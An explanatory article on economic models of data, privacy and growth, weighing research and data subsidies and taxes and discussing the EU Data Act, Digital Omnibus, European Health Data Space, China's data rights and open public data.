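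### Who would pay?

The equations of Cong and colleagues contain no taxes, so they do not specify who would pay for the subsidies. In the case with 2 per cent growth, the production and innovation subsidies would together cost 4.2 times as much as people consume. This would be possible because most of the money would go to researchers and people who share data, who would then return it in taxes. For every $100 of consumption, people would earn $303 in wages, $213 from data and $23 in profits. They would pay $418 in tax and spend $22 on new patents.

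A wage tax would do no harm in this model, because everyone works the same amount whatever the wage. But even a 100% wage tax would raise only $303. A tax on data income would make people less willing to share, and a tax on profits would make patents less valuable. The government would therefore need a fixed charge on each person. This charge would be higher than her wages, so she would have to sell data to pay it.

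The second set of subsidies is somewhat cheaper, at 3.4 times consumption. Both sets require people to accept much lower consumption and much less privacy for years, in return for faster growth later.

### What smaller subsidies would achieve

A government could also use a single subsidy. The table shows the results for the case with 2 per cent growth, calculated from Cong and colleagues' equations.

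| Policy | Cost, relative to consumption | Data per person | Share of people in research | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.82 | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Add a third to production firms' revenue | 0.33 | 0.95 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Double innovators' revenue | 0.13 | 1.02 | 15.1% | 3.2% |
| Pay 96% of innovators' data costs | 1.7 | 3.04 | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Pay 94.7% of researchers' wages | 1.3 | 0.87 | 65.4% | 6.2% |
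| Production and innovation subsidies at their full rates | 4.2 | 3.26 | 67.0% | 12.2% |

Doubling innovators' revenue costs less than half as much as the production subsidy and adds six times as much to growth. It also addresses both shortages, because innovators spend half of the extra money on researchers and half on data.

Subsidising only innovators' data at the full 96 per cent rate would leave people no better off than doing nothing. Output would grow by 4.2 per cent a year instead of 2, but the additional loss of privacy would cancel the gain. That rate is right only if the government also pays for many more researchers to use the data. Without the extra researchers, the best rate is about 89 per cent. People would then share 1.9 units each, output would grow by 3.2 per cent a year, and the overall gain would be worth about 22 per cent of consumption.

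### What a government would need to know

Nobody has measured ξ or κ, but they barely affect the required innovation subsidy if we choose research productivity to match 2 per cent growth in the market. In that case κ has no effect, and varying ξ between 0 and 0.7 only moves the multiple between 18 and 19. The discount rate matters much more. The multiple is 76 if people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, and 10 if they discount it by 5 per cent. The strength of knowledge spillovers matters too, and the model assumes an extreme value for it.

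The government would also have to know what each buyer does with the data. Production firms get a 25 per cent subsidy and innovators 96 per cent, but both buy the same data set, so production firms would have reason to describe their purchases as research. Cong and colleagues note, in discussing privacy, that governments and consumers can hardly tell the uses of data apart. Buyers and sellers would also be tempted to overstate their prices, since at a 96 per cent subsidy each extra $100 on paper would bring them $96 from the government.

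A subsidy on researchers' wages is easier to administer because a researcher, unlike a data set, can't work full-time in both sectors at once. Firms could still relabel ordinary employees as researchers, and many would if the subsidy rate were 95 per cent.

These subsidy rates are therefore more useful for understanding the model than for setting policy. Because the assumption about spillovers is extreme, the smaller policies in the table would probably also speed up growth by less than shown.

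### Why better use of data is not enough

A government might help firms get more out of the data they have instead of paying for more data. In the main version of the two-use model, this can make the problem worse, because payments for data reduce the profits that reward inventions. In the case with 2 per cent growth, raising the weight of data in production, η, from 0.1 to 0.2 would reduce output growth to 1.6 per cent. Making data more useful in research would still not pay inventors for knowledge spillovers.

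Lowering the privacy cost, κ, affects the supply of data instead. Cong and colleagues mention privacy-preserving computation and distributed ledgers (shared databases that no single party controls) as technologies that might lower it. With privacy-preserving computation, a hospital could let researchers run a calculation on its patient records and receive only the result.

If such methods halved κ in the case with 2 per cent growth, people would share 44 per cent more data with almost the same loss of privacy, and output growth would rise to 2.5 per cent. A subsidy gets people to share more by paying them to accept a greater loss. Lowering κ would help everyone without any transfer of money, but it would not close the gap.

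The method must not make the data much less useful, though. If researchers became 16 per cent less productive because they could no longer look at individual records, growth would be no faster than before, although people would still have more privacy.

### Subsidise research or regulate data?

*Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* rejects a tax on data, even though the market uses too much data in the main example of the 2021 model. The tax doesn't bring anyone into research, and it slows growth for a time before the economy returns to its old rate.

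The paper's equations show that if a tax took half of what innovators pay for data, people would in the long run share only 10 per cent less data but consume 30 per cent less than without the tax. They would share much less at first, but as they became poorer, they would be more willing to sell their data. The paper also points out that direct limits on data use favour people alive today at the expense of later generations.

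It recommends subsidising researchers' wages or the profits of the firms that own patents. With its parameter values, the government would have to pay about 77 per cent of researchers' wages to get as many people into research as the planner would. This would cost about 15 per cent of consumption, which is still a lot but much less than the two-use model requires, because spillovers are weaker.

A wage subsidy would also reduce data use by making people richer. The market would use 0.8 times as much data as the planner, down from 2.1 times. People would consume 2.6 times as much under the planner as in the market, down from 6.7 times. The remaining gap comes from markups and from innovators still paying too little for data.

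The two models lead to different conclusions about whether the market uses too much data, but both imply that research should receive more funding. A government that does not know which model is closer to the truth would be safer subsidising research than taxing or subsidising data.

Neither policy solves the problem of a poor economy that generates too little data to grow quickly. *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy* suggests foreign aid for digital infrastructure in that case. Such aid helps only while the amount of data people generate limits how much they share.

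### The EU Data Act

The European Union's Data Act deals with firms that keep data to themselves. It has applied since 12 September 2025 (European Commission, *Data Act explained*) and covers data from connected products such as cars, household appliances and industrial machinery (Bundesnetzagentur, *Data Act*). Users can obtain this data and pass it on to others, so a car owner could give an independent garage the data it needs for a repair. Under the timetable in Digital Watch's *Data Act now in force, more data sharing in EU*, new products have had to allow this access by design since September 2026, and some rules on contracts follow in 2027.

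In the models' terms, the Data Act moves control of data from firms towards consumers, which raises welfare by about 8 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's example. But consumers in the two-use model already own their data, so the gap in that model would remain even if the Act worked perfectly.

The law also lets firms withhold some data. According to a 2026 note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, a firm may refuse to hand over trade secrets in exceptional cases if it can show that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. Some governments want stronger protection. Some of that damage may only be sales lost to a competitor. But a firm that expects to lose its secrets may invest less in developing them, so some protection is reasonable.

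The user decides whether to share the data, so she can weigh her own loss of privacy. But a car or a smart speaker also records other members of her household, and she may not consider their privacy.

### Changes under negotiation

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's data laws, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states agreed their position on 21 October. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February, after which the two sides can negotiate.

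The Commission has proposed ending compulsory registration for data intermediaries to make them easier to start, according to a summary by the Cámara de España (2026), the Spanish chamber of commerce. The reform could have little effect on how much data people supply, because the two-use model already assumes free entry and Ichihashi's results suggest that having more intermediaries may not raise what consumers are paid.

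Another proposal would reduce sharing with public bodies, which can now request data from firms when they can show an exceptional need. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the omnibus would limit this right to public emergencies. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) criticises the design as unclear and lacking a purpose. Provided the data doesn't identify anyone, the case for sharing is stronger here than between rival firms, because a statistics office or a transport planner can use a firm's data without competing with it.

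The most disputed changes concern personal data. Rudl reports that under the member states' position, companies could train AI systems on personal data without asking for consent if they have a "legitimate interest", although people could object. This would increase the supply of data for innovation, where the shortage is largest in the two-use model. But companies would pay nothing for the data, so they would have no reason to stop when the harm to privacy exceeded the benefit. The right to object helps only people who know their data is being used and make the effort to object.

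White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and instead added standards for pseudonymisation, which replaces names and other direct identifiers with codes. These standards lower the privacy cost κ if they make it hard to identify people. Otherwise the cost remains, and people may not know they are bearing it.

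### Health records

The European Health Data Space comes closest to the two-use model. It sets rules for using the same health records to treat patients and for secondary purposes such as research, with controlled access, according to the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies' *The European Health Data Space moves European competitiveness from myth to market*. In the model's terms, treatment is production and medical research is innovation.

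Work on both uses was still under way in 2026. Redacción Médica's *Un paso más hacia la historia clínica única* (2026) reports that in November the Commission set out how countries will exchange clinical data, so that patients can download their records for free in a standard format. For secondary use, the Commission has asked for comments on draft technical requirements for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national systems, according to forschungsdaten.info's *EU-Kommission*.

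Shared rules can spare researchers from negotiating with each hospital separately, and they reduce any one hospital's power to withhold its records, but they don't raise the low reward for inventions. Patients bear the privacy risk, and the harm could be serious because a leaked diagnosis can't be made secret again. Controlled access therefore matters more for hospital records than for data from a washing machine.

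### China's data market

Since 2020, China has officially treated data as a factor of production, alongside land, labour, capital and technology. National guidelines from December 2022 separate the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to sell products made from it. This separation suits a non-rival good because one firm can hold a data set while many others have the right to use it.

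Clearer rights could make firms more willing to sell data, since they would know what a buyer is allowed to do with it. But firms would still fear strengthening a competitor. The rights also mainly benefit the firms that hold and process data, so privacy depends on separate rules, such as China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021.

### Open public data

When a government publishes its own data, innovators get it free, which is equivalent to a 100 per cent data subsidy. The planner would also set a price of zero for data that reveals nothing about individuals, such as weather records. The government doesn't need to know who is doing research, because also letting production firms use the data costs nothing.

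This makes open data the easiest of these policies to defend. The government pays only to collect and publish the data, and the gold discoveries that followed the Landsat images suggest that newcomers benefit most. According to Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2026), the omnibus also covers the EU's Open Data Directive and would combine the rules on public-sector data.

Free data lowers the cost of inventing, but inventors still would not be paid for what their work is worth to others, so too few people would do research. Governments also hold tax, health and police records, which they cannot publish in the same way. With these records, they face the same choice between privacy and research as the planner in the model.
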